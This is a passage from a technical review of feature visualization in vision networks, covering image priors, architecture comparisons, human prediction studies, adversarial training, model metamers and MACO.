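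A feature that appears in only one picture may still reflect what the neuron prefers, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things and each generator may produce a different one. In PIT, DeePSim's images gave the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's from 110 milliseconds onward. Pairs that looked less alike also differed more in the time course of the response (r = −0.29 between similarity and difference in timing), but the difference in average firing rate did not predict similarity. Two images can therefore have equal scores and still excite a neuron in different ways.

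Shared features also need some caution, because both generators learned from ImageNet. Anything common in ImageNet photographs, such as a large object in the middle, could appear in both pictures even if the neuron has no preference for it. Agreement between priors is strongest as evidence when they have little in common. Baek and colleagues' pairing of an ImageNet generator with random blobs was better in that respect, although the blobs could confirm much less detail.

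### When the network processes pictures differently from photographs

Even if a unit does prefer everything in its picture, the picture may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs, which is usually what the viewer wants to know. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which a unit's picture is unrelated to its response to photographs.

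They started with Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), its output unit F for feathers and its output unit D for doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to put out 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of activation maximization, which it did correctly 99.49% of the time. Three further units complete the circuit. With k a large constant, the wiring amounts to

B = max(0, D − kE)

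C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During activation maximization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. As a result, unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every output unit to shuffle all the visualizations, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they made the visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

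A second method needs no classifier. It adds a filter to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50. The filter stays inactive for photographs and switches on only when the unit's activation is much higher than photographs make it. Activation maximization reaches such levels, so the added filter then controls the optimization. All 512 pictures came out nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

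Both methods rely on synthesized images differing from photographs, either in how they look or in how strongly they excite units. These experiments used the hand-written prior from *Feature Visualization*. A generator that produces near-photographic images should make it harder for a classifier like E to distinguish them from photographs, though more of the picture would then come from the generator. The silent filters might still work, since the generator images in XDream also excited units more than any ImageNet photograph did.

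Few networks contain a deliberate trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. If a picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. They fed pictures and photographs through the network and correlated the activations in each layer. They then rescaled the correlation:

similarity = (picture with same-class photographs − photographs of different classes) / (photographs of the same class − photographs of different classes)

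A value of 1 means the picture of a cat is as close to cat photographs as they are to each other. A value of 0 means it is no closer to them than photographs of aeroplanes or flowers are. The value stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

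Some of the mismatch is expected, because early layers respond to colour and texture, and the prior gives synthesized images colours and textures that photographs lack. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences in low-level features, but point out that the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. They measured one network with one prior, and only its output units, whose correct class is known.

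They propose the check as a routine test for new visualization methods, and note that passing it would not prove a method trustworthy. Generators call for particular care because one that always drew a realistic cat would activate cat-related units throughout the network, and so would pass even if the unit being visualized responded only to the ears. A prior may therefore raise the similarity score by supplying the features that the check is supposed to find.

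### What follows from knowing the maximum

Even a perfect search without any prior would describe a unit incompletely, because it would find only the inputs that activate the unit most and least. Geirhos and colleagues formalize this by treating a unit as a function f that assigns every image a value between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those values, and may use any rule to predict f for other images.

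A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between f's maximum and minimum is never wrong by more than half of the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the viewer knows only that f is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way. For every f, there is another function of the same kind with the same maximum and minimum for which the rule is wrong by at least half of the range. They also prove that no rule is guaranteed to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

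A unit that only adds up two weighted pixels shows why. Compare

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Suppose f and g are functions of two pixels. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 when both are black (0, 0), so activation maximization would give identical pictures. But when only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The maximum shows the direction in which each pixel matters but not how much, and it would determine the whole function only if there were a single pixel. The same problem occurs with larger images. A bird on a branch may be the best image both for a unit that depends almost entirely on the bird and for one that depends almost entirely on the branch.

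The proofs concern worst-case guarantees. They show that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, but not that trained networks often contain one. They also cover only one highest-activating and one lowest-activating image. A varied set of images, or activations measured on edited images, would give a viewer more evidence. Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

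### Predicting the effect of a change

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had viewers predict units' behaviour to test the claim that synthesized images isolate what causes a response. They chose units from nine layers of Inception-V1 and, for each unit, a photograph that strongly excited it. They made two copies of the photograph and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants studied nine reference images for the unit and then chose which covered photograph excited it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

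Each group of 50 participants saw different reference images. The two lead researchers also took the test to estimate the best performance one could expect.

| Reference images | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that excite the unit most | 67% | 73% |
| Both types together | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key region | 66% | 70% |
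| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthesized images helped only a little, and no more than photographs did. A rule based only on the assumption that covering the plainer part of the photograph matters less, with no information about the unit, was right 63% of the time, as was a rule that keeps the main object visible. Participants who saw synthesized images also agreed with each other less than those who saw photographs.

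In terms of the lawn mower example, this task measures whether viewers can estimate Δa, the amount a feature contributes to the unit's activation. If the synthesized images had shown only what the unit responds to, they should have had an advantage over photographs, which also show everything around the cause of the response. Zimmermann and colleagues mention two reasons why they might not have had one. The prior may make the images show the cause less faithfully, and the maximum of a function gives little information about the rest of it. The square may also have been too large or badly shaped to cover only the decisive feature, which would have limited every group's performance.

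Their experiment used only one prior, again the one from *Feature Visualization*, so it cannot separate these explanations. Each participant saw only one type of reference image, so someone could test another prior by adding a new group without repeating the earlier ones. The new group could see CPPN pictures of the same units, for instance. If that group did clearly better than 67%, the prior would at least partly explain the original result.

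## Why pictures from different architectures are hard to compare

Suppose activation maximization produces a glossy pepper for the "bell pepper" unit of a ResNet and a green haze for the same unit of a vision transformer. The ResNet may have learned more about peppers, or the search may have suited it better. To find out, a researcher needs a fair comparison. They could use the same settings for all networks, use the settings that suit each network best, or make all the pictures equally close to natural images, but each of these approaches can mislead.

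### Three meanings of a fair comparison

Using identical settings for every network stops the experimenter from favouring one, but the settings may favour the network they were developed on. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers developed most details of the method on a single network, the original GoogLeNet. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. At each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. These settings gave good pictures for GoogLeNet, but that is no reason to expect them to suit a network with different filters and a different depth.

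Choosing the best settings for each network requires a standard for "best", and experimenters have often judged by eye. Suppose one network's units respond to whole objects and another's to textures that nobody could name. An experimenter who tunes for clear pictures will keep strengthening the prior for the texture network until objects appear there too, and the results will no longer show the real difference between the networks. Unequal effort also skews the comparison, since a network that gets 300 trial settings will usually look better than one that gets ten.

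Requiring all pictures to be equally close to natural images can also hide differences between networks. In the stripes-and-dots example, a researcher might accept only images with a log-prior above −3. Dots have a log-prior of −6, so this rule excludes them, and network N yields stripes however strongly it responds to dots.

Closeness to photographs is also a poor measure of how well people understand a network. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made 500 pictures per network with the recipe from *Feature Visualization* and measured their FID, a distance from real photographs of the same classes. A vision transformer scored 258 and a ResNetV2 scored 318, so the transformer's pictures were closer to photographs. In a separate experiment, 174 people tried to predict which of two partly covered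 photographs would excite an output unit more. They found the transformer significantly harder to predict than a ResNet50 or a VGG16 (a convolutional network from 2014 with 16 layers of weights).

### The same weight on different scales

Multiplying N's activations by ten doesn't change how images rank by activation. But if the search can reach only stripes and dots, N's picture at prior weight 1 changes from stripes to dots, because dots now score 94 and stripes 79. This rescaling need not affect what the network computes. Many hidden units output the weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and constant by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves the input to every later layer unchanged. Two copies of a network can therefore give the same output for every possible image and still produce different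 pictures for the same hidden unit.

Dots beat stripes in N when the prior's weight is below

w* = [a(dots) − a(stripes)] / [log p(stripes) − log p(dots)] = (10 − 8) / (−1 + 6) = 0.4

Multiplying the activations by ten raises this limit to 4. Suppose the search can also reach static, which gives both units an activation of 20 before rescaling and has a log-prior of −60. The weight must then also be large enough to exclude static, which sets a lower limit. Rescaling N multiplies that limit by ten too, so at weight 1 the rescaled copy would yield static, which scores 140 against 94 for dots.

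| Network | Correct picture | Weights that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| M | stripes | above 0.17 |
| N | dots | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| N, activations × 10 | dots | 1.9 to 4.0 |

No single weight works for both versions of N. At 0.3, the original yields dots but the rescaled copy yields static, and a viewer might conclude that the copy had learned nothing. At 3, the copy yields dots but the original yields stripes.

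Dividing each unit's activation by its highest response to a set of photographs removes the problem, since both copies then give the same ratios. But the result depends on the photographs. If the set contains stripes but no dots, the divisor for N is 8 instead of 10, so N's normalized activations are 25% too large. This weakens the prior for N but not for M.

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* largely avoids the scaling problem because it adds no penalty to the activation. Instead, it uses the random shifts and rotations and searches over waves rather than pixels. Its optimizer, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor of ten cancels out. With a separate penalty, the factor would not cancel, because it would change the balance between the activation and the penalty. Even without a penalty, the pattern of the gradient across the image depends on the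 architecture.

### How the architecture marks the gradient

Grid patterns come from uneven overlap between a filter's positions. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the filter's weights are equal, and so are the gradients arriving from the layer above, the backward pass gives pixels 3 and 5 twice as much gradient as their neighbours. In two dimensions the factors multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others. The search adds this grid to the image at every step.

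A convolutional layer covers the pixels evenly only when its filter width is a multiple of its stride. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, and ResNet-50's are 7 wide with a stride of 2, so both layers cover the pixels unevenly, with different spacing. VGG's filters move one pixel at a time and cover the interior of the image evenly, but its max-pooling sends each gradient back to only one of four positions. Training makes the weights unequal, which can weaken or strengthen the resulting grid pattern.

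The same jitter is a stronger prior for some networks than for others, because their grid patterns repeat at different intervals. Random shifts across a range of 8 pixels average out a grid that repeats every 4 pixels, but they cover only half of a pattern that repeats every 16.

Skip connections also change the gradient. If a block outputs x + f(x), its derivative is 1 + f′(x), and the 1 lets part of the gradient bypass f. But where a ResNet-50 block halves the width and height of its input, the skip connection uses only every second row and column, so three quarters of the input positions receive no gradient along that path. This may add another grid pattern to the picture.

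A typical vision transformer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. Every pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so there is no uneven overlap. However, the model applies the same filters to every patch and, at this stage, does not relate neighbouring pixels across a border. The search can therefore leave seams between patches or repeat a pattern in each one.

Input size also affects the comparison. CaffeNet takes images 227 pixels wide, while Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, which gives them 1.73 times as many pixels in total. Total variation adds up a penalty over all the pixels, so if the same texture fills the frame, the penalty is about 73% larger for the larger image. Using the same weight for both networks therefore makes the prior stronger for Inception-v3, unless the experimenter corrects for image size.

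Depth compounds these effects because the gradient passes back through every layer. According to Fel and colleagues, practitioners commonly find that deeper networks need more and larger image transformations. A dozen or so were enough for VGG, but no number worked for the newest architectures.

Fel and colleagues measured one symptom of the failure in a vision transformer. They used the search over waves from *Feature Visualization* to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet output units, then compared the average strength of each wave in these pictures with its average strength in ImageNet's training photographs. The synthesized pictures had much more of their energy in high frequencies. The researchers did not observe this excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG. They suggest that *Feature Visualization*'s built-in boost for coarse waves stops working when a network is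 too deep, so fine patterns eventually appear in the pictures.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate depth. A transformer also differs from VGG in its patches, its attention and its lack of pooling, and LeNet is a small network designed for handwritten digits. The spectrum also does not show whether the transformer's units depend on fine detail or the gradient merely introduces it. One could test this by slightly blurring real photographs and measuring how far the activations fall. If they fell no further in the transformer than in VGG, the excess fine detail would probably come from the search. Fel and colleagues propose fixing the strength of every wave in advance, which removes the excess but does not show what caused it.

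### One recipe for seven brain regions

Using the same settings for every target is easiest to justify when the targets share an architecture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* used the same settings for seven regions of a model that predicts human brain activity. All the gradients pass through the same vision network, so differences in strides or patches between networks cannot explain why the pictures for the motion area (MT) show streaks and those for the face area show eyes and noses. The paper attributes the differences to the choice of region alone.

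Even here, the same settings made the search easier for some regions than for others. The search maximizes a region's average predicted activity, and the regions range from 38 points on the brain's surface in MT to 523 in V1, the first visual area. A small region's average is easier to raise, as the paper notes. MT's predicted activity also started lower, at −0.21 for random noise, which left more room for it to rise. It reached 0.49, compared with 0.16 for V1. The penalty on the strength of the waves had the same weight in both searches, so it may have limited V1's search more.

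The experiments reported to support the settings are mainly on the face area. Colour and greyscale searches excited that area almost equally (0.343 and 0.339), but the colour picture had a layer of fine texture over the face. The researchers chose greyscale for all seven regions. They also show five pictures per region, and in the face column they replaced one with the clearest face they had obtained. They disclose this and recommend selecting examples by inspection, because the picture with the strongest activation was not always the most recognizable. Still, the selection favoured the face area, which had the most familiar subject, over the other regions.

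### Phase invariance in VGG-19 and ResNet-50

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) compared two architectures on phase invariance. A phase-invariant unit responds to a striped pattern wherever the bars fall, while other units respond only when the bars fall in particular places. Ordinary activation maximization returns one patch of stripes for either kind of unit, so a single picture cannot show the difference.

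Cadena and colleagues therefore searched for a batch of images at once, maximizing

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term rewards activation. In the second, P is PixelCNN++, a model trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. It computes an image's probability by predicting each pixel from those before it. The last term rewards the distance d between the two most similar images in the batch. Using the minimum distance prevents the search from making two groups of near-identical images, which could have a high average distance. For each unit, λ was the largest value tried, between 0.02 and 20.48, that kept the average activation above 90% of the unit's maximum.

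To measure phase invariance, Cadena and colleagues made a texture twice as wide as a unit's receptive field and optimized it so that every crop would excite the unit. They then divided the average activation of the crops by the average activation of the images in the batch. A value near 1 means the unit responds wherever the pattern falls. Many units in VGG-19 scored high, but scores in the early layers of ResNet-50 were lower, and almost no unit there had crops resembling the images that excited it most. The researchers concluded that the two networks learn quite different early features, although both were trained on ImageNet and have comparable accuracy.

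This evidence is stronger than a visual impression because the index is a ratio of activations within one network, so rescaling the unit does not change it. Rescaling does not affect the 90% rule either, but it does change the weight of the prior relative to the activations. Cadena and colleagues set α to 0.0005 after inspecting some pictures and kept it for every experiment, so PixelCNN++ may have had more influence in whichever network had the smaller activations. They also measured d in the preceding layer of each network, so equal distances need not mean equally different images. They justified the 90% threshold by looking at results from one layer of VGG-19.

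A VGG-19 with random weights was much less invariant than the trained one, which shows that training contributes to its invariance. Cadena and colleagues report no such control for ResNet-50, so its lower scores could come from its architecture, its training or a less effective search. As some outside support, they mention that VGG gives better results than ResNets when used to copy textures and artistic styles. An experimenter could test invariance directly, without an image prior, by showing both networks striped patterns, shifting the bars a little at a time and recording the activations, much as neuroscientists do with cells in the visual cortex.

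### Human understanding of nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured what people learn from the pictures. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. The set included two vision transformers, two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. For each network, they drew 84 units at random and recruited at least 63 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that did the opposite. These were either photographs or synthesized pictures. Participants then chose which of two new photographs excited the unit more.

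The researchers matched the networks on relative activation to avoid biasing the comparison when choosing settings for each one. They used this value to decide when to stop each search, and a second automatic search set the strength of a term that keeps the nine pictures different from one another. This removes the experimenter's judgment from those two choices but does not guarantee equal pictures, because a network with a noisy gradient may reach the required activation through fine static while another reaches it through shapes. The remaining design choices still came from work on GoogLeNet.

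Zimmermann and colleagues found no generally accepted method for synthesizing pictures from vision transformers. They chose not to use a published method that relies on heavy image augmentation, because one of its steps seemed hard to justify. They therefore included transformers in the comparison using photographs but not in the one using synthesized pictures.

People were right about 80% of the time with photographs, and the results differed little between networks. Scores were somewhat lower for ConvNeXt and the transformers than for GoogLeNet. Synthesized pictures helped less for every network, and scores with them appeared to fall as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose. There was no such relationship with photographs.

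If the units of more accurate networks were harder to understand, people should have had more trouble with photographs as well. A decline only with synthesized pictures is what we would expect if a recipe developed on GoogLeNet suited the other networks less well. This isn't proof, because photographs might reveal things about a unit that make up for its complexity. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose the units differently, taking GoogLeNet's only from the ends of its blocks and the other networks' from several kinds of layer.

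The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because they had to choose between the two ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most and least. In a harder version with two ResNet-50s, the researchers drew both photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesized pictures.

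### Clean pictures from adversarially trained networks

People did substantially better with synthesized pictures from the ResNet-50 trained to resist malicious changes than with those from the standard ResNet-50, and better than with those from every other network except GoogLeNet. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already found that such networks yield clean pictures without an image prior.

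An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst alteration δ of limited size ε. It looks for weights θ that minimize

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where L is the classification error for image x with label y. Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50s in this way, on ImageNet and on a version with nine broad classes. They then ran plain gradient ascent on units in the layer before the output, starting from noise or from random photographs. The results showed recognizable features, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starting images. In a standard ResNet-50, the images often still resembled the starting point or contained abstract patterns. Even a standard VGG16 with jitter and rotation, the best of the ordinary networks in their judgment, gave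 much less recognizable pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues add no bias to the search that produces their pictures, which they say depend only on the network. But they also describe adversarial training as a prior on what the network learns, so the prior has moved from the search into the training. The clean pictures describe the retrained network, not the standard ResNet-50, which has different weights.

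Smoother gradients could explain the improvement. For a small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

and the worst δ of length ε adds ε‖∇L(x)‖ to the error. Adversarial training thus roughly amounts to penalizing long gradients with respect to the pixels. If fine static accounts for much of the gradient in a standard network, training will suppress it. The search would then produce cleaner images even if the units responded to photographs much as before.

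Engstrom and colleagues argue that adversarial training changes more than this. They tried to alter one photograph until its activations matched those of another, while limiting how much the pixels could change. In a standard network, a small change was enough. In the adversarially trained network, a close match required changes much larger than the ε used in training, and the altered image came to resemble the other photograph. The same was true for images from classes absent from the training data. These results show that adversarial training changes the network well beyond the immediate surroundings of each photograph. They don't show that its features are easier for people to understand, because all these tests rely on following the gradient.

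Photographs can show what a unit responds to without depending on the search that produces a synthesized picture. For two randomly chosen units, Engstrom and colleagues found the same features in the synthesized picture and in the test photographs that excited the unit most. However, the larger experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that adversarial training probably improves the search more than it makes the units easier to understand. Adversarial training clearly improved people's scores with synthesized pictures, but the nine networks differed little when people saw photographs. If the units had become much easier to understand, both scores should have risen. Even for the adversarially trained network, photographs remained far more helpful than synthesized pictures.

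A researcher who compares a standard and an adversarially trained network by eye would therefore tend to overestimate how much their features differ.

### Showing one network's images to another

A researcher can feed an image made with one network to a second network and record the response, rather than asking a person to compare two pictures. The response depends on the prior as well as on both networks. Fel and colleagues ran this test on the transformer pictures described earlier. Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in between 25% (EfficientNet) and 62% (Xception) of them. When Fel and colleagues switched to their own prior, EfficientNet's score on pictures from the same transformer rose to 63%. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that the transformer relies on features that the other network lacks.

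Model metamers apply the idea to whole layers. A metamer is a synthesized image x that produces nearly the same activations in layer l as a reference photograph x_ref, so the search minimizes

‖f_l(x) − f_l(x_ref)‖²

The two images produce nearly the same activations in that layer and all later ones. If a person sees nothing of the photograph in the metamer, the network is insensitive to differences that matter to people. The correct answer in this test is the photograph's class, so the result does not depend on how a viewer interprets an abstract picture.

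*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the original work by Feather and colleagues (2023), who made metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen image networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. Metamers from early layers remained somewhat recognizable, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave the same result with sounds. Of several changes to the networks or their training, adversarial training helped most, but it did not close the gap with human perception.

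The pattern held across many architectures, so a quirk of one network is unlikely to be the cause. The search method is harder to rule out, because many different images can match the same activations and the search returns only one of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search for large changes to a photograph that a unit ignores. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized the gradient-free images far more often than the metamers, even though the gradient-free images differed more from the original photograph. The two searches have different objectives, so the absence of gradients may not be the reason. But a standard network evidently treats both recognizable and unrecognizable images as equivalent to a photograph, and the search method determines which kind a viewer sees. Cleaner gradients may also partly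 explain why adversarially trained networks do better on metamers.

Several networks can also constrain the same image. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports an optimization that switches from one network to another every few steps. Late-layer metamers from a single network were again unrecognizable, while those from a group of convolutional networks could look natural. The steps taken with the other networks remove patterns that satisfy only one, so each network in effect acts as an image prior for the rest. This prior favours whatever the networks have in common, which could include shared faults, such as similar grid patterns from similar strides.

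### Images on which networks disagree

A search can also target differences between two networks directly. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan et al., 2019; journal version 2020) starts from noise and optimizes an image until two classifiers assign it to different classes. People then classify the image. Since a person can agree with at most one network, every such image provides evidence against at least one. If one network classifies the image as a 3 and the other as a 7, a person who sees a 3 provides evidence against the second network, and a person who sees neither provides evidence against both. Unlike a search for adversarial examples, the method needs no correct label in advance.

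The stripes-and-dots example shows why this can reduce the prior's influence. Suppose the search maximizes a_N(x) − a_M(x) + w · log p(x).

| Image | a_N − a_M | Log-prior |
|---|---|---|
| stripes | 8 − 10 = −2 | −1 |
| dots | 10 − 8 = 2 | −6 |
| static | 20 − 20 = 0 | −60 |

Dots score highest at every weight below 0.8, including zero. The search no longer needs a prior to exclude static, because static excites both units equally and cancels out. With separate searches, N's picture was correct only at weights between 0.19 and 0.40. This benefit depends on the two networks' activations being on a common scale. If N's activations are ten times higher, static scores 180 and dots score 92, so the search again returns static unless the prior is strong enough. Static would also fail to cancel if it excited only one of the networks.

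*Controversial stimuli* compares classifications, which share a scale because each network outputs probabilities. The responses of single units may not share a scale, but a related method, the MAD competition, can still compare them. It changes a source image to raise or lower one model's response while holding the other's fixed, then swaps the models' roles. Only changes within each model matter, so the two models' scales need not match.

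In all these cases the disagreement is real, because the experimenter can measure both networks' responses to the finished image. But the prior still affects which disagreements the search finds. A weak prior may lead to noise that people cannot classify, which counts against both networks and reveals little about how they differ. A strong prior, such as the diffusion models used in some later work on differences between classifiers, limits the search to disagreements on images the prior readily produces.

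### Features that several networks share

Comparing hidden units raises a further problem. The "bell pepper" outputs of two classifiers correspond by definition, but unit 143 in one network has no natural partner in another. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Thasarathan and colleagues, looks for features that several networks have in common. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which splits up the activity of one network, the universal version uses a single list of feature strengths, Z, for all the networks, and each network j has its own decoder D⁽ʲ⁾ that reconstructs its activations:

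Â⁽ʲ⁾ = Z D⁽ʲ⁾

Each entry in Z tends to stand for the same thing in every network, because the same Z has to reconstruct all of their activations. A researcher can then choose one entry, such as one for curved edges, and run activation maximization for it in each network.

Visualizing a feature that both networks share solves the matching problem but leaves the prior in place. Each search still sends its gradient back through a different architecture, so one network may produce a clean curve and the other a curve covered in fine static. Testing each picture in both networks can help explain the difference. If both pictures strongly activate the feature in both networks, the static probably comes from the search. If a picture strongly activates the feature only in the network that produced it, the picture may contain a pattern that only that network responds to, or the feature may not be fully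 shared.

Visualizing the same list of features in every network is least informative about features that only one network has. The list has to apply to every network, so it favours features they share and may leave out the largest differences between two architectures.

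## Priors that use no trained generator

A trained generator's encoder features and training photographs influence every picture it makes. Several methods use no generator and instead search over the image itself or a simple description of it. Fel and colleagues argue that these pictures are faithful because they depend only on the target network. But these methods still make some images easier for the search to reach than others, often because they use statistics measured on ImageNet or settings tuned on a single network.

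### Searching over waves

The 2017 recipe in *Feature Visualization*, developed on GoogLeNet, describes an image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. This is the Fourier parameterization. If z holds the values that the search adjusts, the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where w holds a fixed scale for each wave, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves up to give pixels. The scales follow natural images, in which the typical strength of a wave falls roughly as 1/f, where f is its frequency.

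Suppose that one wave is ten times finer than another, and that strengthening either would raise the activation equally fast. In plain gradient ascent, the finer wave grows 100 times more slowly, because the scale applies both in the gradient for z and when z becomes an image. Adam, the recipe's optimizer, cancels the scale in the gradient, so the finer wave grows only about 10 times more slowly.

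The recipe treats colour similarly. The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so the developers measured these correlations in the training set and recombined the three channels into uncorrelated ones. As a result, the search reaches colours that are common in ImageNet sooner than rare ones.

The parameterization can still produce any image and leaves the activation's peaks unchanged, but it affects which peak the search climbs and how fast. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving its images as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same result. But the parameterization seems to reduce fine patterns even with every other constraint turned off. Either way, the stopping point matters when comparing networks, because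 after the recipe's 2,560 steps the search may be nearly finished for one network and still adding detail for another.

The random transformations add a second assumption, that a unit's response should survive small changes to the image. The search maximizes

E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(w ⊙ z))) ]

where τ is a random combination of shifts, rescaling and rotation. This can misrepresent a precise unit. If a line 100 pixels long rotates by 5 degrees about its middle, its ends move by about 4 pixels. A unit that responds only to a thin, exactly horizontal line would lose it in many of the rotated copies, so the search may settle on a shorter or thicker line. A viewer would then underestimate how selective the unit is. A network with many such units would suffer more than one whose units tolerate small rotations, which is a network bias with no dataset behind it.

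### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues introduced magnitude constrained optimization, or MACO, in 2023, after finding too much fine detail in the recipe's pictures of a vision transformer. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ], where r = E_x |F(x)|

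The average in r is over ImageNet photographs, so each wave has its average strength in those photographs. The finished picture is F⁻¹(r e^{iφ*}). The method has no penalty and therefore no penalty weight to set, and it adjusts half as many numbers as a search over both magnitude and phase.

Fel and colleagues leave the phase free because people recognize objects mainly by phase, according to the vision experiments they cite. A sharp edge appears when many waves change from dark to light at the same place. If a photograph's waves are given random phases, they form cloudy noise with exactly the same magnitudes as the photograph. Fixing the magnitudes rules out fine static, but any recognizable structure must therefore come from the search.

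At each of 256 steps, MACO takes a random crop covering a quarter of the image on average, enlarges it and adds a little uniform noise. Afterwards, an optional mask makes regions transparent where the gradient was weak throughout the search. The mask affects only how the image is displayed, but it limits which parts a viewer can judge.

Fel and colleagues correctly describe MACO as free of any parametric image model, but its fixed magnitudes are a statistic of ImageNet. These magnitudes also impose a hard limit, as a generator's range does. MACO can produce only images with these magnitudes, whereas the other methods without a trained generator can in principle produce any image.

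The Fourier magnitudes determine how closely pixels a given distance and direction apart resemble each other, on average over the picture. Because MACO fixes the magnitudes, all its pictures share these averages. Regular stripes that repeat every 20 pixels make pixels 20 apart nearly identical, and the average photograph has no such repeating pattern. MACO therefore cannot fill the frame with regular stripes, even for a unit that responds to nothing else, although a patch of stripes can still appear in part of the picture.

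How much this matters in practice is unknown. The magnitudes of X-rays or aerial photographs may differ considerably from ImageNet's, so a network trained on such images might respond most strongly to images that MACO cannot produce. This would be easy to test by visualizing an ImageNet network and an X-ray network, each with both ImageNet and X-ray magnitudes, as Xiao and Kreiman crossed generators trained on ImageNet and Places. Computing r for another collection takes a single pass over the images and no training.

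### MACO's scores on three networks

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe on a vision transformer, a ResNetV2 and FlexiViT, a transformer that accepts patches of many sizes. They measured FID, a transfer score and plausibility. The transfer score measures how well six other classifiers recognize the pictures, and the table gives their average. Plausibility is the distance between a picture and the nearest photographs of its class, measured in the target network's layers.

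| Score | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO (lower is better) | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| FID, MACO (lower is better) | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID, Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Transfer, MACO (higher is better) | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Transfer, Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO scores better in every comparison, but the margins vary widely. On ResNetV2, its pictures are much easier for other networks to recognize, with a transfer score more than twice as high, but they are not much more like photographs, since the FID is only 2% better.

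The gains in transfer also differ between targets, at 54 percentage points for ResNetV2 and 24 for ViT. The three networks would have seemed equally easy to visualize with the Fourier recipe, whereas ResNetV2 would have ranked well ahead of ViT with MACO. MACO may suit ResNetV2 better, or it may reveal a real difference that noise obscured with the Fourier recipe. The choice of judges may also contribute, since all six are convolutional networks, which probably share more features with a ResNet than with a transformer. Adding transformers to the panel would show whether ResNetV2 still ranks ahead.

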